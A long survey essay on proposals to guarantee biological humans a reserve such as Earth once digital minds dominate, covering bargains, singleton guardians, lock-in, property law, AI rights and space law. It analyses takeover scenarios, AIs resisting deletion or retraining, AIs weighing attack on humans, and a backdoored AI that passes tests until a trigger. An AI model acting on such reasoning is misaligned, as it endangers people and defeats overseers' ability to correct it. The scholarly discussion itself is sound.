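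If humans received 0.01% of the economy, their share would equal today's whole economy only after the total had grown 10,000-fold, which takes about 13 doublings. That would take around 310 years at 3% annual growth, or a little over 13 years if digital minds doubled the economy every year. Until then, humans living on that share would be poorer than they are now.

Humans who were only as well off as people are today would still be far from getting 90% of the possible benefit. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. Suppose the average person today is five doublings above the level at which life is barely worth living. After 10,000-fold growth, humans with 0.01% of resources would still be five doublings above that level, while humans with all resources would be about 18 above it. The smaller share would give them only 27% of the well-being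 they could have had.

The percentage rises as the economy grows, because giving up 99.99% always loses the same 13.3 doublings. For that to be only a tenth of the total, the total must be 133 doublings, or a factor of 10^40, which is absurd for any economy on Earth but not for the accessible universe. If a hundred billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars, each as bright as the Sun, were divided among eight billion people, each person would have roughly 10^36 or 10^37 times the 100 watts on which a human body runs, or about 122 doublings. The split would then be worth 89% of having everything.

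So under this rule, Shulman and Bostrom's guess is about right if humans share in the wealth of the whole accessible universe, but much too high for the first centuries after the bargain. People whose wants run out sooner would reach 90% sooner. The calculation also assumes that the human population stays at eight billion. It does not apply to people confined to Earth, because it gives humans 0.01% of a hundred billion galaxies, which is ten million galaxies rather than one planet.

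### Honouring the bargain afterwards

The split is most attractive before anyone knows who will win. Suppose humans and utilitarians each have an even chance of getting everything, and each sees the other's total victory as worthless. A contest gives each side an expected 50% of its ideal. The split gives utilitarians 99.99% and humans, if Shulman and Bostrom are right, about 90%. If the split would give humans only 27%, they might prefer the contest, so they have good reason to ask for a larger share in the early years.

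Haggstrom's comparison applies again once digital minds hold the power. By then the bargain has produced whatever benefits it was going to produce, and a utilitarian would think the humans' resources could do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom regard this as the harder problem. It is partly practical, because someone has to enforce the bargain, but they also ask whether it would be morally permissible to keep enforcing it against a vast majority who could make better use of what the humans have.

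They judge the treatment of digital minds by whether people would accept the same treatment for one another. They propose that two beings who function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This still allows some limits on digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond to support each child. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds would not be discrimination, and they would remove much of the pressure on the human share.

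Shulman and Bostrom also point out that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison with the elderly is not very reassuring, because most people who pay for pensions hope to grow old themselves, while digital minds need not expect to become biological humans. The rhinos are a closer match, but the northern white rhino has nearly died out despite human protection.

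Makers could also design digital minds to be content with the arrangement. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes to make it respect its elders. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. A programmer cannot avoid giving a mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. And a digital mind might support human rights without the guilt or inner conflict we would fear in an engineered child. Designing minds this way would make the arrangement easier to live with, but it would do less to show that the arrangement is fair, since a designer could obtain the same consent to a very unfair one.

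### Trading galaxies

Humans may need such a bargain among themselves before any digital minds take part, because they disagree about what space is for. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call the solution moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering.

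They apply the idea to space. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and let the utilitarians have every other accessible galaxy. Each group would get a future close to the best it can imagine. The trade works because some people value the Solar System far more than a region of the same size in a distant galaxy, while a utilitarian does not care where the pleasure happens.

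Such arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to 5–10%. He and Moorhouse are still far from confident, because several things could spoil the trade.

The trade yields much less when both sides want as much as possible. Some people might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, and one galaxy would not satisfy them. Such wants may become more common as people get richer, because people satisfy their easier wants first. Forethought notes that great wealth does not reliably make people generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

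A bargain can also give people a reason to make threats. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice does not care about it, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob is worse off for having met her whether or not he gives in. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on many moral views even a small amount of carried-out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. A reserve carries this risk because whoever controls territory where nobody else may interfere could use it to make such threats.

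Distance cannot resolve some moral conflicts. In the KatjaGrace discussion, the commenter skeptical_lurker imagines one group that values noble struggle and another that wants above all to prevent suffering. Giving the first group its own galaxy would not satisfy the second, which objects to suffering wherever it happens. Bostrom's preserve could face the same objection because it would contain nonhuman animals, and a negative utilitarian might think a galaxy with wild animals contains a very large amount of pain.

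A reserve would not satisfy everyone on the human side either. A 2026 post in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with the view that humanity should hand over to a worthy successor. The post suggests that the two camps might be able to trade. The bargain suits people who mainly want to keep what humanity already has, but people who think a future run by AI would be empty of value, and who want human civilisation to spread as widely as possible, would lose nearly everything by settling for one galaxy.

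Baum and Owe try to accommodate more of these disagreements by dividing up space instead of optimizing all of it for one kind of value. Humanity could give each moral view its own region, like a slice of a pie, and leave the regions around any other planets that turned out to have life untouched, like the holes in Swiss cheese. They hope such a compromise could prevent the war de Garis predicts, because it would let people build advanced AI without threatening those who want to stay human. But de Garis's Terrans fear that artilects would come back from any distance, so they would accept a boundary only if they trusted whoever guarded it.

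The result of a trade also depends on who takes part and when. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that if a few people hold all the power, most moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority might also ban something that a minority values highly. They add that some people may be easier to satisfy now than after they become enormously rich, which favours bargaining early. Biological humans have an even stronger reason to bargain early if they expect to lose power later. Shulman and Bostrom say that a theory of justice based on bargaining comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right, and under such a theory humans with nothing left to offer could claim very little.

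### Deciding without fear

*Sanctuary for Humans* also argues that agreeing on a reserve early might help people make better decisions about everything else. The future could belong to biological humans much like those alive today, or to something much stranger, such as digital people or hedonium. The stranger future might be far better. If virtual lives are as good as physical ones and take fewer resources, the universe could hold thousands or millions of times as many of them.

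People who expect to die in the strange future will find it hard to consider it fairly, which the post compares to reasoning with a gun pointed at one's head. It adds that people are right to be wary, because those who get to shape the future might be eager to do without humans for no good reason. Permanently guaranteeing humans Earth or the Solar System would remove much of the fear on one side and some of the suspicion on the other. This would set aside only one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10^24), and better judgement about the rest would be worth far more than that one system.

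This argument does not require proof that humans deserve a reserve. A utilitarian who thought Earth would be better as hedonium could still support the guarantee if it made humanity even slightly more likely to choose well elsewhere. But the argument works only if people believe the guarantee. A promise that a more powerful party could later withdraw would leave the threat in place. Feeling safe would not remove every bias either. People might still reject a strange future because they care about their grandchildren, their religions and the survival of their languages.

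Some commenters question how the rest of the universe would be divided. One wants every individual to have a say in shaping a share of it. Another asks how anyone could give most of a galaxy's resources to a person who thinks the stars are fake. This commenter also points out that if 0.1% of people wanted to torture copies of a politician, they could do it in their own share even if 95% strongly objected. The first commenter accepts that some general laws would have to apply everywhere, and suggests that people should become wiser before deciding anything in detail.

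Another comment distinguishes humanity's survival from its control of the future. An AI that cared about people only a little might let them live and keep everything else for itself. To people on Earth, this could look much like the outcome the post recommends, with humans safe at home and something strange filling the rest of space. But the post's guarantee is meant to let humans choose what happens in the rest of space, and in the commenter's scenario the AI would already have made that choice.

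## A single superintelligence as the guarantor

A guarantee that Earth will stay reserved for biological humans would have to hold against every power that might ever want the planet, for as long as people wanted to live there. Some writers conclude that only a singleton, a single dominant power, could provide such a guarantee. In a world of many powers, humans could lose the reserve if just one of them didn't respect it.

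### One aggressor is enough

Yudkowsky argued for a single guarantor in 2001 by imagining that superintelligences appear one after another. Each founds a "polis" (a term from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*), a community of uploads with its own hardware and rules, so that everyone can choose the rules they want to live under. In his example, twelve of the first fourteen AIs are good, and the other two are evil but keep to themselves. The fifteenth is an evil aggressor that swallows everyone in the Solar System not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares the succession of AIs to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

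Even a small risk from each new superintelligence would add up. If each had an independent one per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63% after a hundred arrivals and over 99% after five hundred. Biological humans could not fight such a machine, so they would be safe only if superintelligences stopped appearing or something stronger policed the new ones.

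The argument that protecting Earth requires a single superintelligence assumes that attack is easier than defence. Yudkowsky notes that weapons advanced far more than defences in the twentieth century, but he thinks either could have the advantage at the limits of technology. If defence is easier, he worries that a polis with unbreakable defences could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could stop it. Such a "hell polis" would be a moral reason to want a singleton, but it would not put Earth in danger. A friendly superintelligence that controlled only Earth and its surroundings could then keep invaders out, though it could not stop others from taking the sunlight.

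Biological humans could also lose Earth without an attack. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes a future in which minds that devote no resources to play, art or even consciousness outgrow those that do. The slower-growing minds hold a shrinking share of resources, and keeping a whole planet for biological humans would put anyone who did it at a similar disadvantage. A partial agreement to slow down would not help much, because those outside it would gain whatever its members gave up. Bostrom argues that under such conditions only a singleton could prevent the loss. In *What is a Singleton?*, he writes that a singleton could deliberately change which kinds of mind prosper, and that there is no firm reason to expect evolution to lead in a good direction without help.

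*On Eating the Sun*, a forum essay, describes a similar race, in which rival powers have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly because whoever has more machines has an advantage. But the essay suggests that a single coordinated regime would probably use up the Sun too, since it could always rebuild the machines as something else later. A singleton that ended the race would therefore protect a reserve only if it also wanted one.

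Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* reports that Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton. The essay adds that the first general AI might become one even if human politics never produces a world government. Yudkowsky and Tegmark both make an AI the guarantor, which could at least think as fast as the minds it had to police.

### The Sysop

The Sysop, short for "system operator", would run the Solar System at first and later all of human space. Yudkowsky imagines that people could do anything they liked with the matter they owned, but would get an "illegal operation" error if they tried to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at someone's house. His point is that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome, though he admits that the scenario sounds like a child's fantasy.

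Everyone who uploaded would receive an equal share of the Solar System, or one six-billionth in 2001. To keep minds from becoming poor by copying themselves, Yudkowsky suggests requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give it enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. This would relieve some of the pressure on Earth, because a growing population could not demand that the planets be divided again.

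He also argues that it seems fair to give Earth to the people who stay if they make up at least as large a share of humanity as Earth does of the Solar System's mass. Earth is about three millionths of that mass, equivalent to 18,000 people out of six billion. Excluding the Sun, it is about one part in 450, or 13 million people. Enough people would probably stay to pass either test, but he treats a kilogram of Earth as worth no more than a kilogram of Jupiter.

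The people on Earth would still live under the Sysop. Yudkowsky hopes its presence would be "utterly unobtrusive". But it would have to stop anyone on the planet from founding a hell polis or creating an AI on a home computer to torment it, which would require knowing what was running on every home computer.

Yudkowsky expected a friendly superintelligence to choose the Sysop arrangement for itself if rival powers turned out to be as dangerous as he believed. He did not want programmers to install it. If the superintelligence found instead that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that people would hate living under a Sysop so much that their frustration outweighed the suffering in hell polises, it should prefer many independent civilisations.

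By 2004 Yudkowsky was writing about how an AI should choose a future rather than which future it would choose. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the AI work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wanted to be, and that it act where those wishes agree. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would not really help him.

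In his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that people are happier when they direct their own lives. He imagines a good superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and disappear once nobody needed it. But he believes he must not program even this preference into an AI. He seems to have moved away from the Sysop because he came to think that a designer should not choose humanity's form of government, even by predicting what a wiser mind would choose.

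The 2004 proposal would give a reserve some protection. Yudkowsky wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity into a particular future. He also says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so a determined minority could perhaps block the conversion of Earth. But keeping Earth for humans forever is also a particular future, so a permanent reserve would need much broader agreement than a temporary one. The AI would also consult the wishes people would have if they knew more, and some who now want to remain biological might change their minds if they did.

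### Tegmark's four guardians

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* includes four scenarios in which a superintelligence with no rivals lets humans live. As Conn's summary shows, the scenarios differ in what people know about the AI and how much control they keep.

The "benevolent dictator" is an AI that openly runs society and enforces strict rules. Most people approve of it, but its power does not depend on their approval.

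The "protector god" is close to all-knowing and all-powerful, but it hides, and many people doubt that it exists. It makes people happier only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny. This may be the most comfortable of the four to live under, but people cannot complain to a ruler they do not know about, and it has made no promise they could hold it to.

The "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence that prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can. Humans still run their own affairs, with help from robots slightly less intelligent than they are, and some people become cyborgs. The drawback is that technological progress stops forever.

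In the "zookeeper" scenario, some humans survive but feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They understand their situation but cannot change it.

The gatekeeper is the most attractive model for guarding a reserve because it has the narrowest task. But by forbidding all other superintelligence, it would keep the most capable digital minds out of space, and proposals for a reserve usually try to let both humans and digital minds flourish. A more suitable guardian would restrict digital minds only near Earth.

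An AI whose goal concerns only one place could endanger everything outside it. *The Friendly AI Game* describes a suggestion, made at a meet-up in London, to build an AI that cares only about one small area. Another participant replied that such an AI would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. A guardian that cared only about Earth's safety might seize every star within reach to build better defences. It would need limits on what it could take as well as instructions on what to protect.

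### What enforcement requires

A guardian would have to know about everyone who could reach Earth and stop any attack before it arrived. It would also have to keep its goal unchanged while it learned and upgraded itself, and pass the same goal on to its successors and distant colonies.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is the fullest study of these tasks. It examines whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could last for millions of years or longer. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The paper assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, so it resembles a singleton, though humans might have set its goals.

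Such an institution could assign an AI to watch every person. When the paper was written, hardware that roughly matched a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the size of the world economy. But the paper cites estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take between 12 and 39 years, and would cut the annual cost to less than one per cent of today's economy.

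Watching digital minds would be harder, because they might be cleverer than the AIs that watch them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, so the institution might have to forbid all AI more capable than its own. They also suggest that much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to prevent others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or leaving for regions it did not yet govern.

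Distance limits how quickly a guardian can react. Light takes about four hours to reach Earth from Neptune, so a guardian on Earth would learn of trouble there four hours late, and its orders would take another four hours to arrive. To a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, those eight hours would feel like eleven months. The guardian could avoid this delay by stationing copies of itself throughout the Solar System.

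The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so a message and its reply would take more than eight years. If a colony there sent ships to attack Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, they would take 42 years to arrive, and the guardian would have 38 years to prepare after it saw the launch. If the ships travelled at 99% of the speed of light, the guardian would have about two weeks. The colony might have spent centuries preparing out of sight.

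A guardian also could not easily catch colonists who left without permission. If they had a year's head start at 99% of the speed of light, a pursuer at 99.9% would need 110 years to catch them. The guardian would therefore have to bind colonists before they left, perhaps by sending a copy of itself on each ship or by allowing only minds that shared its goal to leave. Finnveden and colleagues note that if many independent groups set off in different directions, the chance to coordinate them could be permanently lost.

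They add that unauthorised travel would stop being a threat once the institution had sent out its own colonists and controlled all the resources within reach. This would make Earth safer, but an institution meant to protect one planet would then rule everything around it. Digital minds who agreed to leave Earth alone might reasonably refuse to be governed everywhere else.

### Keeping one goal for a trillion years

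*What is lock-in?*, a forum survey of definitions, includes one from Riedel, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to lock in a wide range of values for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Storing the goal is the easy part. The institution could keep many copies in different places, compare them regularly and correct any that differed from the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check, the majority of three copies will be wrong in about three checks in 10,000, and the majority of nine in about one in 80 million. The method works only if the errors are independent, so it would not fix a mistake in the designers' description of the goal, which every copy would contain.

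Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that an AI would keep the goal while it learned about the world. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can change, and an AI's values might be similar. The words in a goal can also change meaning, which matters for a guardian told to protect "humans" while people are altering their bodies and brains.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. Before an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss the answer. It could frequently reset working AIs to a version it had already tested. Supervisors who had not heard a worrying argument could watch those who had. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments at all, or stop progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge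 that some of these methods would be seriously wrong if they could harm the AIs, so a society that cared about digital minds might have to accept a less stable guardian.

A superintelligence guarding a reserve for humans might, if it kept thinking about ethics, come to agree with Haggstrom that happier minds could make better use of the territory. If it refused to reconsider its ethics, it would keep humans safe, but its mistakes on other moral questions could last a trillion years.

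The authors are most confident about storage and about defending the institution once it is dominant. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

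These estimates cover what is possible rather than what will happen, and they assume that people first learn to give AI the goals they intend. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark asks how to make machines understand our goals, adopt them and retain them. Most of the precautions against drift only help a machine retain its goals, which would make a guardian that had adopted the wrong goal more dangerous.

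In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, called his own discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He said that no in-depth technical report supported it and that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised him on this point. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided such a report, but had no long-lived example to cite. Finnveden and colleagues argue that past regimes fell to invasion, ageing leaders, new technology and revolt, and that a dominant institution staffed by loyal AIs could avoid all of these. Their argument is a good reason not to infer too much from Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, but it does not rule out new ways for such an institution to fail.

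They also suggest that rival groups with different values could jointly design an AI guardian that embodies their compromise and has the military power to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom worried that digital minds would have little reason to honour an agreement with humans once they held the power. If the guardian held the power instead, it would not matter if either side later changed its mind. Humans would have to help design the guardian while they still had enough influence to insist on their terms.

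### If the guardian is wrong

The obvious danger is that nobody could undo a mistake. Bostrom says that other states may overtake or invade a state that turns bad, whereas a whole civilisation turns bad if a singleton does. The guardian would also use its power to suppress anyone trying to correct it.

One reply is that losing Earth to an aggressor would be permanent too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the guardian is bad from the start, but a good one would keep Earth safe forever. Without a guardian, suppose humans would have a 0.1% chance of losing Earth each year. Their cumulative risk would reach 10% after about 105 years, so the guardian would be safer over any longer period. But this comparison treats all bad outcomes as equally bad. An aggressor that wanted Earth's matter might kill everyone quickly, while a guardian with a twisted idea of protection could keep people alive in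 misery for a very long time.

Another reply is to make the guardian changeable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They think a society could also make itself stable gradually, for decades at first and then for centuries, while people decided what to keep. This seems better than fixing everything on the first day. But anyone who wanted Earth could try to gain control of an approved source. If digital minds could vote, they might outnumber humans, and if only humans could vote, a more intelligent party might persuade them to give up their protection.

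In an exchange preserved in Yudkowsky's *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop mutated in some unforeseen way and needed a "mid-Eternity course correction". He wondered whether its makers might program it to stop once the people it protected had developed far enough. Yudkowsky rejected the word "programmed", because he thought of a Sysop as a friendly superintelligence that had made its own decision. Such a guardian could correct itself, but it could also decide that guarding Earth was no longer worthwhile.

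Humans would also struggle to check whether a guardian was trustworthy. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing an AI in simulated crises and using software tools to read its thoughts. Their tests work best when the testers are at least as capable as the AI, so that they can spot any clue that might reveal a crisis is fake. Humans would be less capable than a superintelligence. Even able testers cannot produce every situation. For instance, an AI could behave perfectly until it saw the prime factors of a very large number that nobody has managed to factor, and then turn on its makers. The AI would recognise the factors at once, but the testers could not produce them to see how it would react.

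They answer that a guardian does not need to be a superintelligence. Many AIs of roughly human ability could run a stable institution, and similar AIs could do the testing. But these AIs would stay in control only if nobody built anything much more capable, so the institution might have to ban such minds throughout its territory. Humans would then have a guardian they could hope to understand, but digital minds would have to give up much of what they wanted from space. If the institution allowed more capable minds, it would need a more capable guardian, which humans would find harder to check.

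A guardian that could be trusted to keep people alive might still treat them as property. In its notes on Tegmark's book, the consultancy Innovation Vista lists the zookeeper among the friendly AIs that want to coexist with humans, even though the humans it keeps are miserable. People in Bernal's human zoo would be happier, but only because they would not know they were in one. Yudkowsky's answer is the transparent Sysop, which steps in only to prevent harm. This would be much better than a zoo, but that depends on what the Sysop counts as harm. An AI that began by stopping murder might go on to stop dangerous sports, and nobody on Earth could overrule it.

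A guardian could reduce this risk by policing only Earth's borders and leaving the inhabitants to govern themselves. It would still have to watch for weapons on Earth that could threaten it. It would also have to control departures, because people who got beyond its reach could build a rival and return to seize Earth. People could therefore keep the right to leave only if they accepted the guardian's supervision wherever they went.

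## Law, property and treaties as the guarantee

If humans already own Earth, property law might protect it without the need for a ruler. Digital minds that trade with one another will want courts, contracts and secure titles, and a court that upholds an AI's title to an asteroid could also uphold a family's title to a farm. Moravec would build the law into the machines' minds, but other writers think the machines would obey it for their own reasons.

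### Hanson's country for retirees

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that law matters more than how weak robots are or what they value. Most of his students had told him they wanted robots that were weak, stupid and died young, while experts at a workshop mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson compared the question to choosing a foreign country to retire to. He thought people making that choice care more about low prices and neighbours who won't rob them than about whether the inhabitants are feeble or what their values are.

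Hanson argues that humans will be like those retirees once machines are vastly more capable than humans. They will have few skills to sell, so they will depend on the machines to respect their property. He is hopeful if the machines "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. A machine that let others seize a human's property would then have reason to worry about its own.

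Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which uploads, or ems, crowd into a few dense cities and do nearly all the work. Humans live elsewhere on income from their investments, and get rich because the economy doubles every month or so. People who own nothing have to rely on charity or insurance. Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two by the calendar before something stranger follows, so human property would not have to survive for long, though fast ems would experience the era as many centuries.

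Neighbours can also push people off their land without stealing it. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers the fear that other people's richer descendants will outbid one's own for houses with a sea view. He notes that in some ways this gets worse as the bidders become more alike. By that reasoning, digital minds should compete less with humans for such places, since software doesn't need a sea view, though its owner might want the sea to cool computers and the land for solar panels.

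The weak point in Hanson's argument is the assumption that everyone would live under the same law. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native American nations could occupy their land but not sell it to private buyers, and that the government could end their right by purchase or conquest. The ruling did not make the settlers' own titles less secure. Digital minds could likewise keep strong property rights for themselves and deny them to humans. They would have more reason to hesitate if many of them were nearly as slow and unproductive as humans, because those minds might expect to be excluded next. Human owners would therefore be safer in a world with many old or slow uploads than in one where every digital mind was far ahead of humans.

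*Prefer Law to Values* also drew the objection that fair markets exist only where something stops the powerful from cheating. Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, points out that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would be much better than one that only traded with them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson does not dispute this, but he thinks shared values are harder to secure, because proving that AIs and all their successors will keep certain values would take very strict control, whereas older generations have often paid younger ones to stay loyal. A commenter answers that property is a social convention. If so, the younger generation would decide whether the payments still had any value.

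### Zones on a map

Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" in *Life 3.0* divides Earth into three kinds of zone. Machines run factories and computers in their own zones, where nothing biological lives. In mixed zones, humans, cyborgs, uploads and robots live side by side. Human-only zones ban both machines with at least human-level intelligence and technologically enhanced people. Life there is much as it is today, though people are richer.

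Tegmark doubts that this world would come about, since a superintelligent AI might take control before anyone drew the zones. Even if the zones existed, he doubts they would last, because he sees no strong reason for minds far cleverer than humans to keep respecting human property.

The zones could also disappear even if everyone respected property rights. If a human-only zone is only land owned by like-minded people, it shrinks whenever one of them sells to a machine. Suppose 1% of the remaining human-owned land is sold to machines each year and none is bought back. Humans would hold 37% of the original zone after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years. To keep the zone, the owners would have to forbid such sales, giving up part of what libertarians usually mean by ownership.

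### Giving AIs rights to protect humans

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs would have more reason to keep the peace if they owned property. They start from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI turns out to have the wrong goals, the company can delete or retrain it. This gives the AI a reason to resist, and the company a reason to act before the AI can.

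They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If both attack, each gets 1,000 units of value. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Humans and AIs divide territory in the outcome where neither attacks the other. In episode *44* of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Salib whether the good outcome was one where the AI does what it likes with Jupiter and humans do what they like with Earth. Salib agreed that this was roughly right for the simplest version of the model. But in that version the division does not last, because each side would still gain by attacking. A contract not to attack would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

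Salib and Goldstein's solution is a long series of small trades. Humans might sell an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but AIs would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them. In the model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has received more than the 5,000 units it could have gained from a surprise attack.

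This sum does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to just 3,000, and attacking is better. The payoffs are only illustrative, but an impatient mind could have good reason to prefer the attack.

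Both sides must also believe that trade will continue. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after AIs have rights, since neither side wants to keep trading while the other attacks. Filan suggested that AIs would improve faster than humans, so both sides might foresee a day when the AIs could take everything. Humans would then want to strike before that day, and the AIs would want to strike before the humans did. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about this. He pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but finds it cheaper to buy Guatemalan coffee.

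Guatemala is a useful comparison because it could not defend its land against the United States. But Guatemalans have coffee to sell, while the people in a reserve may have nothing that digital minds want. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once AIs have bought the resources they want, unless human labour is still worth paying for. They think it could be, for instance if AIs were short of chips and hired people to free chips for other work. An AI that was short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Land is more like energy than like chips, because machines could use a reserve's sunlight and rock, so the argument gives AIs more reason to protect human workers than human land.

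The winner of a war would also lose resources. In another of their illustrations, fighting destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of victory, so each expects to end up with 40% and should accept any peaceful split that gives it more. If humans were certain to lose, the AIs would expect 80% from a war, so they would still do better with a peaceful split that left humans less than 20%. If AIs valued Earth only for its share of the Solar System's mass outside the Sun, a war that destroyed more than 1/450 of their resources would not be worth fighting.

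Humans could make an attack less worthwhile by threatening to destroy whatever the AIs hoped to capture, as retreating armies burn crops. The threat might protect a city full of factories, but not the planet's rock, which people cannot destroy. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI powerful enough to win with almost no losses. To keep AIs from becoming that powerful, they would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep their abilities private. Digital minds spreading through space would probably do all three, far from any human court.

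Even useful trading partners are not always safe. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition took the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Trade suffered badly, but the king and the nobles could do little to stop the Inquisition, which collected the money while the rest of the country bore most of the losses. A reserve could have the same problem if one faction of digital minds wanted Earth and the loss of trade with humans would fall on the others.

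### What space law allows

A bargain that gave space to digital minds and Earth to humans would need someone with the right to give space away, and at present nobody has that right. The Space Treaty Project, which campaigns for a new agreement, quotes Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which outer space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. The United States, for example, cannot own Mars, so it cannot offer Mars in exchange for a promise about Earth.

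The Outer Space Treaty is less clear about private ownership. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* describes a reading in which the treaty forbids only claims of national sovereignty, so people and companies could still own land in space. Dennis O'Brien's *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* argues instead that any act of exclusion violates Article II, even a safety zone around a base. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023), current agreements do not settle whether private operators can claim territory or own what they extract.

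The Brookings Register editorial *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025) reports that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan already have systems for licensing the use of space resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property. The Moon Agreement of 1979, an earlier attempt at shared rules, did not win the support of the major space powers.

The answer matters for a reserve because it determines what humans can offer in return for Earth. If private owners can claim asteroids and AIs can own property, digital minds could settle most of the Solar System without asking anyone, and humans would have no space to offer. If O'Brien is right, no digital mind may fence off any land in space unless the law changes. Humans could then ask for a guarantee of Earth in return for changing the law, as long as digital minds could not simply ignore it.

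Current proposals are mostly about how humans should share space with one another. Future Timeline's *New report argues for ownership of the Moon* (2022) describes a proposal by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, to divide the Moon into regions and privatise it. In *Star Wars* (2025), Common Wealth argues for keeping space as a commons and protecting it from corporate lobbying. Barentine and Venkatesan, in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves* (2026), are particularly concerned about military uses.

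*Space governance* (Moorhouse, 2022) calls for a fair distribution of resources and warns against locking in decisions too soon. It also notes that transformative AI could bring both opportunities and difficulties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, both Forethought researchers, lists the governance of space among the problems to work on before AI speeds up economic growth. Moorhouse's warning is in tension with the case for promising humans a reserve early. The proposal in *Sanctuary for Humans* would satisfy both by guaranteeing humans a home first and leaving the rest of space undecided.

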